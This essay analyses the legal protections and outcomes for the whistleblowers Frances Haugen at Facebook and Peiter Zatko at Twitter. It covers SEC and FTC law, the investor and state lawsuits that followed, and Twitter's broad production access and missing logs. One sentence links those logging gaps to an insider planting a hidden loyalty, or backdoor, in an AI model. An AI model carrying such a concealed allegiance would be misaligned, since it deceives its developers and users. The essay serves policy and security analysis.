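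Haugen hesitated at first because she did not want an adversarial relationship with Facebook. Tye argued that she should file anyway because a report to the SEC would trigger the protections of Dodd-Frank and SOX, and because the SEC was one of the agencies most likely to take enforcement action.

### How Tye's legal claims hold up

Tye was right about Dodd-Frank, which has protected only people who report to the SEC since the 2018 *Digital Realty* ruling. He overstated the point for SOX, which also covers reports to Congress or to a supervisor. He added that everyone who files with the SEC is protected from retaliation, even if the agency never acts. That is true of people who reasonably believe they are reporting a violation. This standard helped Haugen because her legal theory was new and open to doubt.

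Angwin then asked whether any of this helped someone who had already left. Both statutes forbid employers from discriminating against a whistleblower "in the terms and conditions of employment". Facebook could no longer fire or demote Haugen, and reinstatement and double back pay are of little use to someone who resigned. Tye, who said he did not have the text in front of him, replied that the wording should still cover retaliation connected with employment. He expected courts to interpret it as they had interpreted Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which bans discrimination at work, and the False Claims Act, the "qui tam" statute that lets private people sue over fraud against the government.

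The first analogy is sound. In *Robinson v. Shell Oil* (1997), a case about a bad reference, the Supreme Court held that Title VII protects former employees. The second analogy is weaker than Tye suggested, because federal appeals courts disagree. The Tenth Circuit refused in 2018 to apply the False Claims Act to retaliation after employment, and the Sixth Circuit accepted such a claim in 2021. The Labor Department's SOX rules count former workers as employees. A former employee whom Facebook had blacklisted with other companies would therefore have had a fair argument. But a lawsuit over copied documents is harder to describe as a change in the terms of anyone's employment.

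Other lawyers were divided on whether the federal protections extend to former employees. Experts told Arbel (2021), in *Could Facebook sue whistleblower Frances Haugen?*, that they do. But a press report excerpted by the law firm Epstein Becker Green quoted lawyers who were unsure whether they cover former employees who talk to Congress.

Tye also said that federal law stopped Facebook from blocking Haugen's communications with the SEC or Congress, and that her confidentiality agreement contained an explicit exception for them. He could rely on Rule 21F-17 for the SEC, since the National Law Review notes that it lets a person hand over even documents that the company considers confidential. That rule does not mention Congress. SOX forbids an employer to retaliate over a report to Congress on a listed subject, but it does not change the employee's contract. The exception in the agreement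 may therefore have been Haugen's best defence for the documents she gave to Congress because, if Tye described it correctly, Facebook had agreed in writing that she could make those disclosures.

His remaining worry was that Facebook would sue anyway. Even a frivolous claim, he said, "could be very costly and devastating for her". Neither statute would have prevented Facebook from filing one. Haugen could have raised the statutes in her defence, but only after she, or someone on her behalf, had started paying lawyers.

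### The SEC, Congress, the states and the press

Haugen's legal protection depended on who received her disclosures. It was strongest for disclosures to the SEC, where Dodd-Frank, SOX and Rule 21F-17 all applied. For disclosures to Congress, she had SOX and the exception in her agreement.

She also shared documents with the attorneys general of California, Massachusetts, Vermont, Nebraska and Tennessee. SOX does not list state officials among its protected recipients. California's whistleblower law would probably have protected her for the documents she gave that state, if it protects former employees at all. Elsewhere, the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 offers partial protection. It gives people immunity from trade-secret claims when they disclose a secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official to report a suspected violation of law, but it does not bar claims for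 breach of contract.

Haugen's disclosures to the *Wall Street Journal* had the least protection, and they came first. According to Arbel, she began talking to the paper in December 2020, while she was still a Facebook employee and months before she contacted Whistleblower Aid. If Facebook had found out that winter and fired her for it, she would have been in much the same position as the two Boeing auditors who lost their case in 2011.

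David Colapinto, a whistleblower lawyer, argued that the press disclosures should be protected too. The Secretary of Labor had decided decades earlier that environmental and nuclear-safety whistleblower laws protected disclosures to the media, and Colapinto believed Congress had modelled SOX on those laws. But the Ninth Circuit had already ruled in the Boeing case that SOX did not protect such disclosures. Arbel noted that no court had tested the question under Dodd-Frank.

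Tye argued that Haugen was protected because she had gone to the SEC, Congress and state authorities, and that any suit would be frivolous. But none of those reports protected what she gave the *Journal*, so his conclusion does not quite follow. Lisa Banks, another lawyer experienced in such cases, thought Facebook could allege that Haugen had broken her nondisclosure agreement, leaked trade secrets or made defamatory comments. Lawyers quoted by Michigan Public (2021) added breach of fiduciary duty, the special duty of loyalty that senior managers owe a company. That claim would apply only if the whistleblower had been an executive, and Haugen was a product manager. The contract claim looks like the serious one, though Colapinto thought the public-interest purpose of her disclosures could have made the agreement harder to enforce.

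### Why Facebook held back

For a while, Facebook did not rule out suing Haugen or retaliating against her. Antigone Davis, its head of safety, told the Senate that the company "would never retaliate against someone for speaking to Congress", but she did not mention speaking to the *Journal*. Monika Bickert, another executive, repeatedly called the documents "stolen" in interviews. When the Associated Press asked her whether Facebook would sue or retaliate, she said, "I can't answer that." Colapinto considered this language threatening.

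The lawyers who spoke to Arbel nevertheless thought a lawsuit would be a mistake. Banks said Facebook might sue to frighten other employees rather than because it had a strong case, but that the result would be a "disaster" for the company. Neil Getnick, who also represents whistleblowers, said a lawsuit would look like a big company bullying a courageous individual, at a time when Facebook had strong reason to avoid angering the authorities further. A lawsuit could also have allowed Haugen's lawyers to demand more internal records and question executives under oath.

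The Markup reported on October 9, 2021 that Facebook had taken no legal action against Haugen, and no suit against her has come to light in the five years since. No court has therefore ruled on whether the law protected her, on any of Tye's arguments, or on the documents she gave to the press. She may have been safe mainly because she was famous and sympathetic. A less prominent insider who relied on the same arguments would take a bigger risk.

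### What the practical protection cost

Haugen stayed anonymous while it was useful to her, dealing with officials and reporters under the name "Sean". According to Tye, her first instinct was to remain anonymous. He told her this was reasonable but that she could not speak publicly about policy while anonymous, and she chose to speak publicly.

By then, Whistleblower Aid had built a team to redact the documents before they went to Congress, bought hardware, and paid for lawyers, security, media coaching and travel. It had also hired three outside law firms and a public relations firm. By early October 2021 it had spent well over $250,000, which Tye said Haugen could not have afforded. Tye had spent about $13,000 on lawyers when he reported his own concerns about surveillance in 2014, and he counted himself lucky to have the money.

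The secrecy that protected Haugen also made her case hard to fund. Whistleblower Aid could not ask donors to support a client whose existence it had to hide, so it spent hundreds of thousands of dollars before the public knew there was a Facebook whistleblower, and then opened an online appeal. This is a considerable financial risk for a small charity. Whistleblower Aid spent about $2.1 million in total as recently as 2024, so one case on this scale would take up more than a tenth of a year's budget.

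Richer supporters began helping Haugen after she identified herself. Luminate, a philanthropic organisation founded by eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, helped her with the press and with governments in Europe. Omidyar's investment firm had also given Whistleblower Aid $150,000 the year before. Such donors can partly offset the imbalance between an individual and a company of Facebook's size, but an insider can't count on their help when deciding whether to copy a file.

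### No SEC case, but a lawsuit by investors

Tye's second reason for going to the SEC was the prospect of enforcement, but by early October 2026 no SEC action over Haugen's complaints had come to light. The SEC keeps its investigations confidential, so it may have examined the complaints closely and decided against a case. It is also running out of time to seek civil penalties, because it generally has five years to do so and most of the statements in her first eight complaints date from 2021 or earlier. Without an SEC enforcement action, Haugen cannot receive an SEC award, however much money other authorities collect from the company.

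Investors took up her theory instead. On November 12, 2021, Ohio's attorney general, Dave Yost, sued the company, by then renamed Meta, on behalf of the state's public employees' pension fund, claiming more than $100 billion in damages. MediaPost's *Meta Can't Shake Securities Fraud Suit Over Statements About Content, Teen Safety* says that the suit drew largely on Haugen's information. Its four subjects also appear in her complaints: cross-check, the ranking algorithm, Instagram's effect on teenagers and duplicate accounts. Of the cases that followed her disclosures, this one depends on them most and comes closest to testing whether her complaints described securities fraud.

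Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gave a partial answer on September 30, 2024, in *Ohio Public Employees Retirement System v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2024). Meta had asked her to dismiss the investors' lawsuit, which challenged 60 statements. At that stage a judge assumes that the investors' factual claims are true and decides whether they would amount to fraud, so she did not find that Meta lied.

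The claim about duplicate accounts failed, although Howard Fischer, the former SEC lawyer who doubted Haugen's complaints, had thought it the most promising. The investors relied on the internal presentation about 5,000 new accounts, but the judge found that they had not shown that the sample was representative of Facebook's users as a whole, or even who had made the presentation. Meta had also warned investors that duplicates were "very difficult to measure at our scale".

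The claims about ranking also failed. Zuckerberg had called the 2018 change a success because it improved users' experience. The judge treated this as an opinion, and the investors had not shown that it was false or that he disbelieved it. She dismissed a promise of "significant steps" against misinformation as too vague for anyone to rely on. She treated a flat denial that Facebook amplifies ideas people disagree with as a statement of fact, but it too was no longer part of the case when she considered intent.

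By then, only the claims about cross-check and Instagram were left, covering two statements about cross-check and roughly a dozen about teenagers. The judge had found enough in the investors' account to treat these statements as false or misleading. For a comparison with hidden loyalties, it matters that Haugen's complaint about what an algorithm did to everybody failed as securities fraud, at least in the investors' version, while her complaint about secret favours for particular people survived. This is probably because "we apply the same rules to everyone" is much easier to prove false than "our ranking makes people happier".

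On intent, the judge considered what each executive knew. She accepted the inference that Zuckerberg and Nick Clegg, then the company's head of global affairs, knew the truth about cross-check, because both had taken part in its decisions and had spoken about it in detail. She refused to draw the same inference about Bickert and Andy Stone, the company spokesman, without evidence that they had seen the contrary reports. The internal documents helped the investors less here than one might expect. The investors had quoted some damning conclusions from the *Journal*'s articles, including that the company was "not actually doing what we say we do publicly", but could not say who had written or received the reports.

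She applied the same reasoning to the research on teenagers. The investors alleged that any Meta employee could read it, but that did not show that a particular executive had. Zuckerberg, Davis and Karina Newton, Instagram's head of policy, had publicly discussed the research, in some cases before Congress, and this counted against them. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, had referred to outside research when asked whether social media was good for children, and the judge found too little evidence that he knew his statements were false. An insider who copies a report should therefore try to keep the names of its authors and recipients with it.

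According to Mondaq, the ruling also found that the investors had adequately alleged that the misstatements caused their losses. The case then moved into discovery, when each side must hand over evidence, according to *In re Meta Platforms, Inc. Securities Litigation*, a page by the investors' law firm, BLB&G. MLex's *Shareholders push to certify class in Meta securities case* reports that the pension funds have asked the court to let them represent all investors who bought the shares in the relevant months of 2021. There is no known verdict or settlement.

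### The states and the juries

State attorneys general got much further than the SEC. On October 13, 2021, more than a dozen of them wrote to Facebook about cross-check and vaccine misinformation. A month later, a bipartisan group announced a consumer-protection investigation into the company. Eight states led it, including all five whose attorneys general had received documents from Haugen.

Twenty-nine states sued Meta in 2023, accusing it of designing features to keep children hooked, misleading the public about the risks, and collecting data from children under 13 without parental consent. The trial opened in Oakland on August 18, 2026, and Meta settled eight days later. Hunton's *Court Approves Meta Settlement With 29 States Over Alleged Harms to Children* puts the payment at about $12.2 billion over ten years. It could rise to $17.1 billion if certain conditions are met, including rival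 platforms accepting comparable terms. Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing.

Some of the terms resemble what Haugen had asked Congress for. Teenagers may choose a chronological feed of posts from their connections, without a personalised algorithm. Meta must also accept an independent auditor who, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), will have wide access to information and may take concerns to the states. This falls well short of the access she wanted for outside researchers, because the auditor's job is to check the settlement's safety measures.

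Haugen's documents clearly helped to start this case. Ortutay and Chan (2026), in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, trace the investigation to newspaper reports, beginning with the *Journal*'s in 2021, that Meta knew Instagram could harm teenage girls. It is harder to say how much of the settlement rests on her documents. The states spent years gathering their own evidence, the claim about young children's data had little to do with her complaints, and another former Meta employee, Arturo Béjar, testified at the trial. The states probably would not have begun when they did without her, but by 2026 they no longer needed her files to prove their case.

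Two juries had already found against Meta in March 2026. In Los Angeles, a jury held Meta and YouTube responsible for a young woman's depression and anxiety and awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. In NEPM's *A Facebook whistleblower sees real change coming for social media accountability* (2026), Haugen said the jurors heard about internal Facebook research, including experiments with turning off notifications at night and letting users see less negative content. In her view, they awarded so much because the company had these tools and chose not to use them. Her account suggests that internal research was as useful to this plaintiff as it had been to her. It does not suggest that the jurors relied on the documents she copied, since plaintiffs can obtain such records directly through discovery.

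The other March verdict came in New Mexico, where jurors found that Meta had hidden what it knew about child sexual exploitation and harm to children's mental health. Associated Press' *New Mexico jury finds Meta violated consumer protection law* (2026) reports a $375 million penalty, and in August a judge ordered Meta to pay a further $567 million into a fund for the state's young people. The research on teenagers that Haugen disclosed overlaps with the mental health claims. The exploitation claims have much less to do with her disclosures, because they relied heavily on test accounts that state investigators had set up while posing as children.

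A second New Mexico case, which the state filed in 2021, is closer to Haugen's original theory. On September 25, 2026, a jury found that 26 of 29 public statements by Facebook and its executives were wilfully deceptive. *Eight Years On, Cambridge Analytica Scandal Catches Up With Meta* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that nine of these concerned Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that obtained data from millions of Facebook profiles. The rest included claims about hate speech, violence and misinformation. The jurors watched a recorded deposition in which the state's lawyer questioned Zuckerberg at length about content moderation, including cross-check.

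The jury counted violations by estimating how many people each statement could have reached. It assigned 2.1 million to each of 11 statements in major news outlets, roughly the state's population, and 1,386,648 to each of 15 statements on the company's own channels, roughly the state's Facebook users in 2020. The total is 43,899,720. At the maximum of $5,000 per violation, Meta would owe more than $200 billion, but a judge has yet to set the amount and will probably choose far less. Meta disagrees with the verdict and says the First Amendment protects how it manages its platforms. Meta also won a few points, and ETV Bharat's *New Mexico Jury Finds Facebook Liable For Deceiving Users About Privacy Protections* (2026) reports that jurors did not accept that the company had made false claims about removing harmful content, including covid misinformation.

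The Cambridge Analytica scandal had been public since 2018, so Haugen's disclosures did not contribute to that part of the verdict. They probably contributed to the part about moderation, because her documents revealed how many prominent accounts escaped the rules, but none of the reports on the verdict credits her. The verdict is relevant mainly as a legal example, because New Mexico put claims similar to those in her SEC complaints to a jury under a consumer-protection law. The state had to prove that the company had deceived the public, but not that the deception had affected the share price.

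### New laws in Europe, none in Washington

Haugen's disclosures also reached the European Union while it was debating the Digital Services Act, its main law on online platforms. She testified for nearly three hours before a committee of the European Parliament on November 8, 2021. She said the law could become a "global gold standard", warned against loopholes, and argued that Europe's many languages could force platforms to fix their systems rather than moderate content mainly in the major languages. She returned in May 2022, after negotiators agreed on the text, to press for serious enforcement.

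The Act requires the largest platforms to assess the risks their systems create, to offer a feed that does not rely on profiling the user, and to give approved researchers access to data. These duties closely resemble Haugen's demands, but they did not originate with her. The European Commission's proposal of December 2020 already contained versions of all three, nine months before the *Journal* published anything from her files. She gave supporters of the strict provisions vivid evidence at a useful moment, and may have made those provisions harder to weaken.

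In the United States, Democrats on a House committee announced the Justice Against Malicious Algorithms Act on October 14, 2021, nine days after Haugen testified. According to Cullen, the bill would have limited platforms' immunity from lawsuits when they knowingly or recklessly used algorithms to recommend harmful content. It never became law. The Los Angeles plaintiff's lawyers got around the same immunity, known as Section 230, by challenging the product's design rather than its content. Haugen said the judge accepted that companies are responsible for how they build digital products, as they would be for a car.

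### What Meta did about its own research

Haugen could copy so many documents, including other teams' research on teenagers, because Facebook gave its staff wide access to them. In October 2021, within weeks of the first stories, the *New York Times* reported that Facebook was restricting some internal discussion groups on safety and elections to people who worked on those subjects. The company said it was doing this because leaks damaged its teams' work and morale and led outsiders to misunderstand complicated subjects.

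A more serious allegation came in September 2025, when the *Washington Post* reported on documents that current and former employees had given to Congress. The employees said that after Haugen's disclosures, Meta's lawyers began to screen, edit and sometimes block research into young people's safety in virtual reality. They said the lawyers also suggested ways to keep sensitive findings from outsiders, such as conducting the research under attorney-client privilege. Meta denied suppressing research. It said that the employees had strung together a few examples to fit a false story, and that it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including youth safety, in the division concerned since the start of 2022.

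Meta's figure is fair evidence against the claim that the research stopped, but it does not refute the allegation that lawyers shaped what the researchers could ask or write down. A study can be approved after someone has removed its most awkward question. The employees' evidence concerns one division and does not establish what happened on Facebook or Instagram.

Meta had an obvious motive for caution about internal research, whatever its lawyers actually did. Its research had contributed to newspaper stories, an investors' lawsuit and a multistate investigation, and the 2024 ruling allowed investors to use executives' public discussion of that research as evidence of what the executives knew. A company in that position can reduce its legal risk by fixing the problem its researchers found, or by ensuring that fewer people find it or write it down.

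## Zatko's complaint that Twitter broke its FTC order

Haugen's lawyers had to argue that Facebook had told investors something false and that investors would have cared. Peiter Zatko made the same kind of argument about Twitter, but he could also rely on a 2011 FTC consent order that bound the company to stated security practices for 20 years. He alleged that Twitter had never complied with it.

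### The break-ins of 2009 and the order of 2011

Between July 2006 and July 2009, Twitter gave almost all its employees administrative control of the service, which let them reset any user's password, read private messages and post under anyone's name. Intruders gained the same control twice in early 2009, according to the FTC papers attached to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Permanent Injunction, Monetary Relief, and Other Equitable Relief* (2022).

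In January 2009 an intruder ran a password-guessing program against Twitter's public login page, which accepted thousands of wrong guesses without locking the account. The password was a common dictionary word in lower-case letters. Intruders then posted from nine accounts, including those of Fox News and Barack Obama. They offered Obama's 150,000 followers a chance to win $500 of free gasoline. In April another intruder broke into an employee's personal email, found two similar passwords stored in plain text, and used them to work out the employee's administrative password.

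Twitter's privacy policy had promised "administrative, physical, and electronic measures" against unauthorised access. The FTC called this promise deceptive and listed basic precautions Twitter had failed to take, including limiting each person's administrative access to what their job required. The commissioners approved the settlement five to none, according to Senator Markey's office. Twitter, which was still privately owned, did not admit breaking the law.

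The order forbade Twitter to misrepresent "in any manner, expressly or by implication" how well it protected users' nonpublic information, such as email addresses, phone numbers and private messages. This ban was to last until March 2031, or for 20 years after any later federal lawsuit over a breach of the order. Twitter also had to run a written security programme, put a named employee in charge of it, identify foreseeable risks (including unauthorised administrative control) and regularly test its safeguards.

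An independent professional had to assess the programme after the first 180 days and then every two years, but only for ten years. Twitter had to send the FTC the first assessment and could keep the later ones on file unless the agency asked for them. It also had to keep, for five years, any document that contradicted or called into question its compliance, which would include an engineer's memo warning that the access controls did not work.

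### The $150 million settlement

In May 2022, six weeks before Zatko filed his complaint, Twitter settled a case over a different breach of the order. It had asked users for phone numbers and email addresses to secure their accounts, and from at least May 2013 to September 2019 it did not properly tell them that it also used these details to target advertising. Advertisers could upload customer lists, which Twitter matched against the contact details it held.

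More than 140 million people had supplied a phone number or email address on this understanding. About two million did so to set up two-factor authentication, in which Twitter texts the user a code at login, and 37 million did so to be able to recover a lost account. Another 104 million did so because Twitter had detected suspicious activity and asked them to verify their identity.

The law allowed a penalty of up to $46,517 for each violation. If a court had counted each user as one violation, the maximum would have been about $6.5 trillion. Twitter agreed to pay $150 million, which was about a dollar per user and about 4 percent of its 2019 revenue.

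The government accused Twitter of breaking only the order's ban on misrepresentation. It did not allege any failure in the security programme, which became the centre of Zatko's complaint.

The settlement also replaced the 2011 terms with a longer and stricter order, attached to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2022). The ban on misrepresentation now expressly covers how Twitter collects and deletes data, and which third parties can see it. Twitter must control access to every database that holds users' information and monitor its systems for unauthorised attempts to reach that information. It must tell the FTC within 30 days about any breach that affects 250 or more users, if the breach exposed data that identifies them or the law requires notice to a government body. A senior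 manager must certify each year that the company is complying.

Outside assessments now continue for 20 years, and the FTC must approve each assessor. The assessor may not base any finding mainly on statements from Twitter's management, and the company may not mislead the assessor about anything material. These terms suggest that the FTC already knew it could learn little from the earlier assessments.

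Zatko left Twitter in January 2022, so his evidence concerned compliance with the 2011 order. When his complaint became public in August, Twitter was still within the 180 days it had to set up the new programme.

### From his hiring to the Senate hearing

In July 2020 teenagers tricked their way into Twitter employees' accounts, took over the profiles of Joe Biden, Barack Obama and others, and used them to swindle people out of more than $100,000 in bitcoin. Jack Dorsey, then chief executive, responded by recruiting Zatko, a well-known hacker often called Mudge who had worked at Google and at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Zatko joined the executive team that November and took charge of information security, privacy engineering, physical security, information technology and user support.

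Zatko told senators that engineers brought him the problems and that he repeatedly raised them with the other executives. In his written answers to the senators' follow-up questions, he said that by late 2021 he was presenting figures on unmanaged data at almost every executive meeting. Several executives told him they already knew about the problem, but would not spend their own departments' resources on it.

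Parag Agrawal succeeded Dorsey in November 2021. The following month, according to Zatko, executives gave the board's risk committee a misleading account of the company's security. Zatko objected and began preparing a correction. Twitter dismissed him on January 19, 2022. He then sent the committee his own description of the most serious problems and reviewed it with the new head of information security.

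On July 6 his lawyers at Whistleblower Aid, the nonprofit that had represented Haugen, sent disclosures to the SEC, the FTC and the Justice Department. Members of Congress also received them. CNN and the Washington Post published the allegations on August 23, and CNN (2022) said it got its copy from a Democratic congressional aide. Haugen, by contrast, had dealt with a newspaper herself months before her lawyers filed anything.

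Zatko testified before the Senate Judiciary Committee on September 13 under subpoena, though the committee's chairman, Dick Durbin, said he had not been unwilling to come. The hearing record, the committee's *Data Security at Risk* (2022), includes the main disclosure with 40 exhibits and a second disclosure with six, so senators could compare his testimony with company documents.

### Who could reach the live service, and who would know

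Zatko told the committee that half the company had access to Twitter's production environment, the live systems that run the service and hold its users' data. Most large technology companies let engineers test changes on a separate copy. Twitter had none, so its engineers tested on the live service, and every engineer got access on joining. Several told Zatko that anyone with this basic access could work out how to post as any user. He and a vice president of revenue engineering pushed for a test environment, but the engineering department did not treat it as a priority.

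This closely resembles the failure the FTC described in 2011, that Twitter had not restricted employees' access to what their jobs required. The two cases differ in degree, because employees in 2009 had ready-made administrative tools, while those in 2021 would have needed some skill to find the right systems. But the 2011 order required Twitter to identify the risk of unauthorised control and guard against it. According to the disclosure, Twitter was having about one security incident a week serious enough to report to a regulator, and about half of its 500,000 servers ran outdated software.

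Broad access is less dangerous if a company can see who used it. Senator Chuck Grassley asked in writing whether Twitter would know if an employee had improperly looked at users' data, and whether it would know which data the employee had seen and what they had done with it. Zatko (2022) replied in *Questions for the Record*, "In general no." He blamed inadequate access control, poor knowledge of what data the company held, and "insufficient logging (and/or insufficient monitoring of logs)". Several times he needed to find out what had happened on a system or who had opened a file, and staff told him there was no way to tell.

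The "and/or" in that answer matters because an investigator could still read logs that Twitter kept but nobody watched, while no later investigation could recover the facts if Twitter never made the logs. Zatko also allowed for exceptions, and the best-known case of spying at Twitter may be one. In 2019 US prosecutors charged two former employees with passing users' data to Saudi Arabia. Grassley said the data concerned more than 6,000 people, so somebody must have been able to reconstruct at least part of what the two employees had opened.

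Even with these exceptions, this allegation probably matters most to an AI developer, because a company with the same gaps might never find out who had planted a hidden loyalty in its model.

### Data that Twitter could not find or delete

Zatko traced much of the access problem to Twitter not knowing what data it had. Engineers who studied the data in their own time found that Twitter knew the purpose, intended use and deletion date of only about 20 percent of it. They sampled the rest and found phone numbers and addresses. Staff could not restrict access to information that nobody could locate, so Twitter gave them wide access to keep the service running.

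Zatko illustrated the problem with web cookies, the small files that sites place in users' browsers. After the French privacy regulator objected to how Twitter handled cookies, Twitter's engineers tried and failed to trace which internal systems depended on them. They then changed the cookies on the live service and waited to see what broke.

Grassley also asked whether Twitter could delete a person's data on request, as California and EU law require. Zatko answered that it could not while he worked there, because it did not know where users' data was. He said the company had known of this problem for over ten years, and that he did not see how it could fully answer a subpoena for everything it held on one user.

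Twitter could quickly assemble a detailed profile of a user, even though it could not promise to erase everything it held about them. In *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2022), Zatko says the chief technology officer asked him whether a user who was harassing executives was dangerous. Zatko found an employee who could help, and ten minutes later he had the user's name, home address, current location, phone number and accounts on other platforms.

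### Foreign agents

At the hearing, Grassley said that, according to the disclosures, India had placed at least two suspected agents inside Twitter and the FBI had told the company about at least one Chinese agent. According to Zatko, the Indian government had forced Twitter to hire people who worked for the government.

These claims are hard to check from public documents, but the general danger was real. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reported that two weeks before the disclosure became public, a jury had convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter manager for the Middle East, on six charges related to spying on users for Saudi Arabia. His conduct dated from years before Zatko arrived, so the case supports Zatko's account of Twitter's weakness but doesn't confirm his claims about India or China.

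Zatko also said that an agent could be useful without users' private data. The agent could report whether threats against local staff were making executives more willing to censor posts, or whether Twitter had noticed a government's disinformation campaign. Almost any employee could have told a foreign service that Twitter was largely unable to detect intruders. By Zatko's account, Twitter usually learned of infiltration from outsiders or by accident, and he thought his own discovery of an agent might have been the first to come from a deliberate search.

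### Spam accounts

Twitter told investors that spam or false accounts made up fewer than 5 percent of its "monetizable daily active users", or mDAU. This measure counts accounts that log in on a given day and can see advertising. Twitter left out accounts it had already identified as spam, then estimated how many spam accounts remained.

Suppose 260 million accounts are active one day and Twitter excludes 50 million of them as spam. It samples the remaining 210 million and estimates that 4 percent, or 8.4 million, are also spam. Twitter can truthfully report a figure below 5 percent, although 58.4 million of the original 260 million, or 22 percent, are spam. As with Facebook's two percentages for hate speech, the figure is accurate only as a share of the total the company chose.

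Zatko argued that Twitter had avoided finding out how much spam there was on the whole platform, and did not really accuse it of calculating the 5 percent wrongly. He said that in early 2021 he asked the head of site integrity how much there was and was told "we don't really know". He added that executives could earn bonuses of up to $10 million for raising mDAU but had no comparable reward for reducing spam. He therefore called it a lie when Agrawal publicly claimed, in May 2022, that Twitter had strong incentives to remove as much spam as it could.

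The spam allegation is the weakest of the main ones. Zatko gave no count of his own to compare with Twitter's, and he didn't list measuring spam among his duties when he described them to the Senate. Agrawal's remark about incentives also sounds much like puffery. Bonuses that reward growth make the remark less believable, but advertisers dislike paying for fake audiences, so Twitter had some incentive to remove them.

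### Misleading the board and the FTC

The disclosure accused executives of deceiving the directors and the regulator, mostly with statements that were literally true. The Washington Post described examples from the material for the board's risk committee. One slide accurately reported that 92 percent of employees' computers had security software installed, but omitted that the software had found about a third of them insecure. Another implied that fewer people had excessive access, but counted only the few hundred with the most powerful administrative rights. The number with broad access to core systems was in the thousands and had grown slightly.

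In his written answers, Zatko described Twitter using a similar method with the FTC. When the agency asked about a technical weakness, Twitter would present one specific case in which it had fixed the problem, and word the answer so that the exception sounded like the rule. Zatko called this "word play". According to the disclosure, when the FTC asked whether Twitter deleted the data of people who had left, the company replied that it deactivated their accounts.

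The 2011 order covered some of this because it banned misrepresentation by implication as well as outright lies, so a misleading example could break it even if every word was true. But the FTC would first have to notice, and Zatko thought it lacked the resources or technical knowledge. He told senators that it was "letting companies grade their own homework". He wanted it to demand underlying data and use auditors whom the company neither chose nor paid. The revised order gives the FTC a veto over the assessor and bars the assessor from relying mainly on management, but Twitter still has to hire the assessor.

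Zatko could describe first-hand what executives knew and what he had told them, but not what Twitter said to the FTC. Senator Marsha Blackburn asked him whether he had ever been in calls or meetings with the FTC and heard Twitter make specific misrepresentations (Carpenter, 2022, *Why Twitter executives shouldn't sweat a whistleblower's Senate testimony too much*). In written answers submitted after the hearing, he introduced his example of a misleading reply with "I was made aware". To establish what Twitter said, an investigator would need Twitter's letters or the people who wrote them, and the FTC at least had the letters.

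The same caution applies to Zatko's allegation about machine learning, which he heard only a few days before his dismissal and could not investigate. He said that Twitter lacked the licences for data it had used to train some of its core models, and that executives and directors had known this for years. This is the only one of his main claims that concerns models, and it is about Twitter's right to use the data, not how the models behaved.

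### How the same facts supported two claims

Whistleblower Aid grouped the allegations by the law Twitter had supposedly broken. The disclosure accused the company of misleading the FTC about security and privacy, violating SEC rules for public companies, and making fraudulent and material misstatements to investors and the board. These accusations relied on many of the same facts.

Zatko claimed that half the staff could access the live systems and that Twitter generally could not trace what they did there. This could violate the 2011 order even if Twitter had never made a public statement about it, because the order required a working security programme. If Twitter had also told users or the FTC that it limited access properly, that statement would be a second violation. The FTC would not have to prove that any investor had relied on the statement.

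Weak security is not in itself a securities offence, so the SEC's lawyers would have to find a statement to shareholders that was false or that misled them by leaving something out. One example would be a description of the company's legal risks that omitted a known and continuing breach of the order. The lawyers would also have to show that the misstatement was material and, for fraud, that the people responsible knew the truth or recklessly ignored it.

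The order makes that second claim easier to prove too. Haugen's lawyers had to predict that families would leave Instagram and advertising would suffer. Zatko's lawyers could point to a legal liability that an investor would want to know about, because Twitter had just paid $150 million for breaking the same order. Jon Leibowitz, who chaired the FTC when it settled with Twitter in 2011, said that the facts Zatko alleged, if true, would violate both the order and the FTC Act. KTVZ's *How much trouble is Twitter in with regulators?* describes another breach so soon after the second settlement as extraordinarily dangerous for the company and its executives.

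Zatko's seniority also helped to show intent. In the investors' case against Meta, the judge refused to infer that some executives knew about internal research merely because they could have read it. Zatko had presented the figures in meetings himself, so he could name the people who had heard them. His evidence about the board also suggests knowledge, because an executive who edits a slide to hide a problem presumably knows the problem exists. Directors are not investors, however, so misleading them is not automatically securities fraud.

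An existing order matters to an FTC complaint mainly because violating it can bring civil penalties, which a first deception normally does not. The FTC can also compare the company's conduct with the duties written in the order, so it has less need to argue about what counts as reasonable security.

Zatko doubted that the penalties alone would achieve much, because in his experience one-off fines had not changed Twitter's priorities. Executives and investors could treat each fine as an exception that would not affect future revenue. He had seen more effect from measures that kept hurting a company, and suggested fines set as a share of revenue, a ban on making money from particular data until the company fixed the problem, and personal liability for executives. On this view, the 20 years of assessments attached to the $150 million settlement mattered more than the money.

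### Twitter's reply and the takeover dispute

Twitter called the disclosure "a false narrative" that was full of inconsistencies and inaccuracies and lacked important context. It said it had fired Zatko for ineffective leadership and poor performance, and that his "opportunistic timing" seemed designed to attract attention and harm the company, its customers and its shareholders.

Twitter told reporters that engineering and product staff could access the live systems if they had a specific business reason, and that departments such as finance and sales could not. This may not contradict Zatko's figure, because engineers and product staff could make up half of a technology company. If so, the dispute is over whether so many of them needed access and whether anybody checked their reasons. Twitter also said that it had procedures to begin deleting a user's data, but did not say that it normally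 finished deleting it.

The accusation of poor performance is harder to judge from outside. Zatko ran security for 14 months, so he shared responsibility for some of the failures he described. But most of them began before he joined, and Twitter had hired him because of them. Even if he performed poorly, his description of the failures could still be accurate.

The question of timing arises because Elon Musk was trying to get out of buying Twitter. Musk had agreed in April 2022 to pay $44 billion, then publicly questioned the number of spam accounts, and on July 8 announced that he was withdrawing. Twitter sued him in Delaware four days later. Zatko's disclosure, dated two days before Musk's announcement, had a section accusing Twitter of lying to Musk about bots. The disclosure became public in August, while Musk's lawyers were preparing for an October trial, and they soon tried to use it.

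Whistleblower Aid said that Zatko had begun the process before Musk became involved and had not been in contact with him. KTVZ carried a statement on Zatko's behalf saying that he had not known about the SEC's award programme when he decided to come forward. The dates support his account on security, because he made those complaints inside Twitter before his dismissal in January, and Musk agreed to buy the company in April. They support it much less on spam, because the passage about Agrawal responded to a statement made during the dispute, so Zatko or his lawyers must have written it with the takeover in mind.

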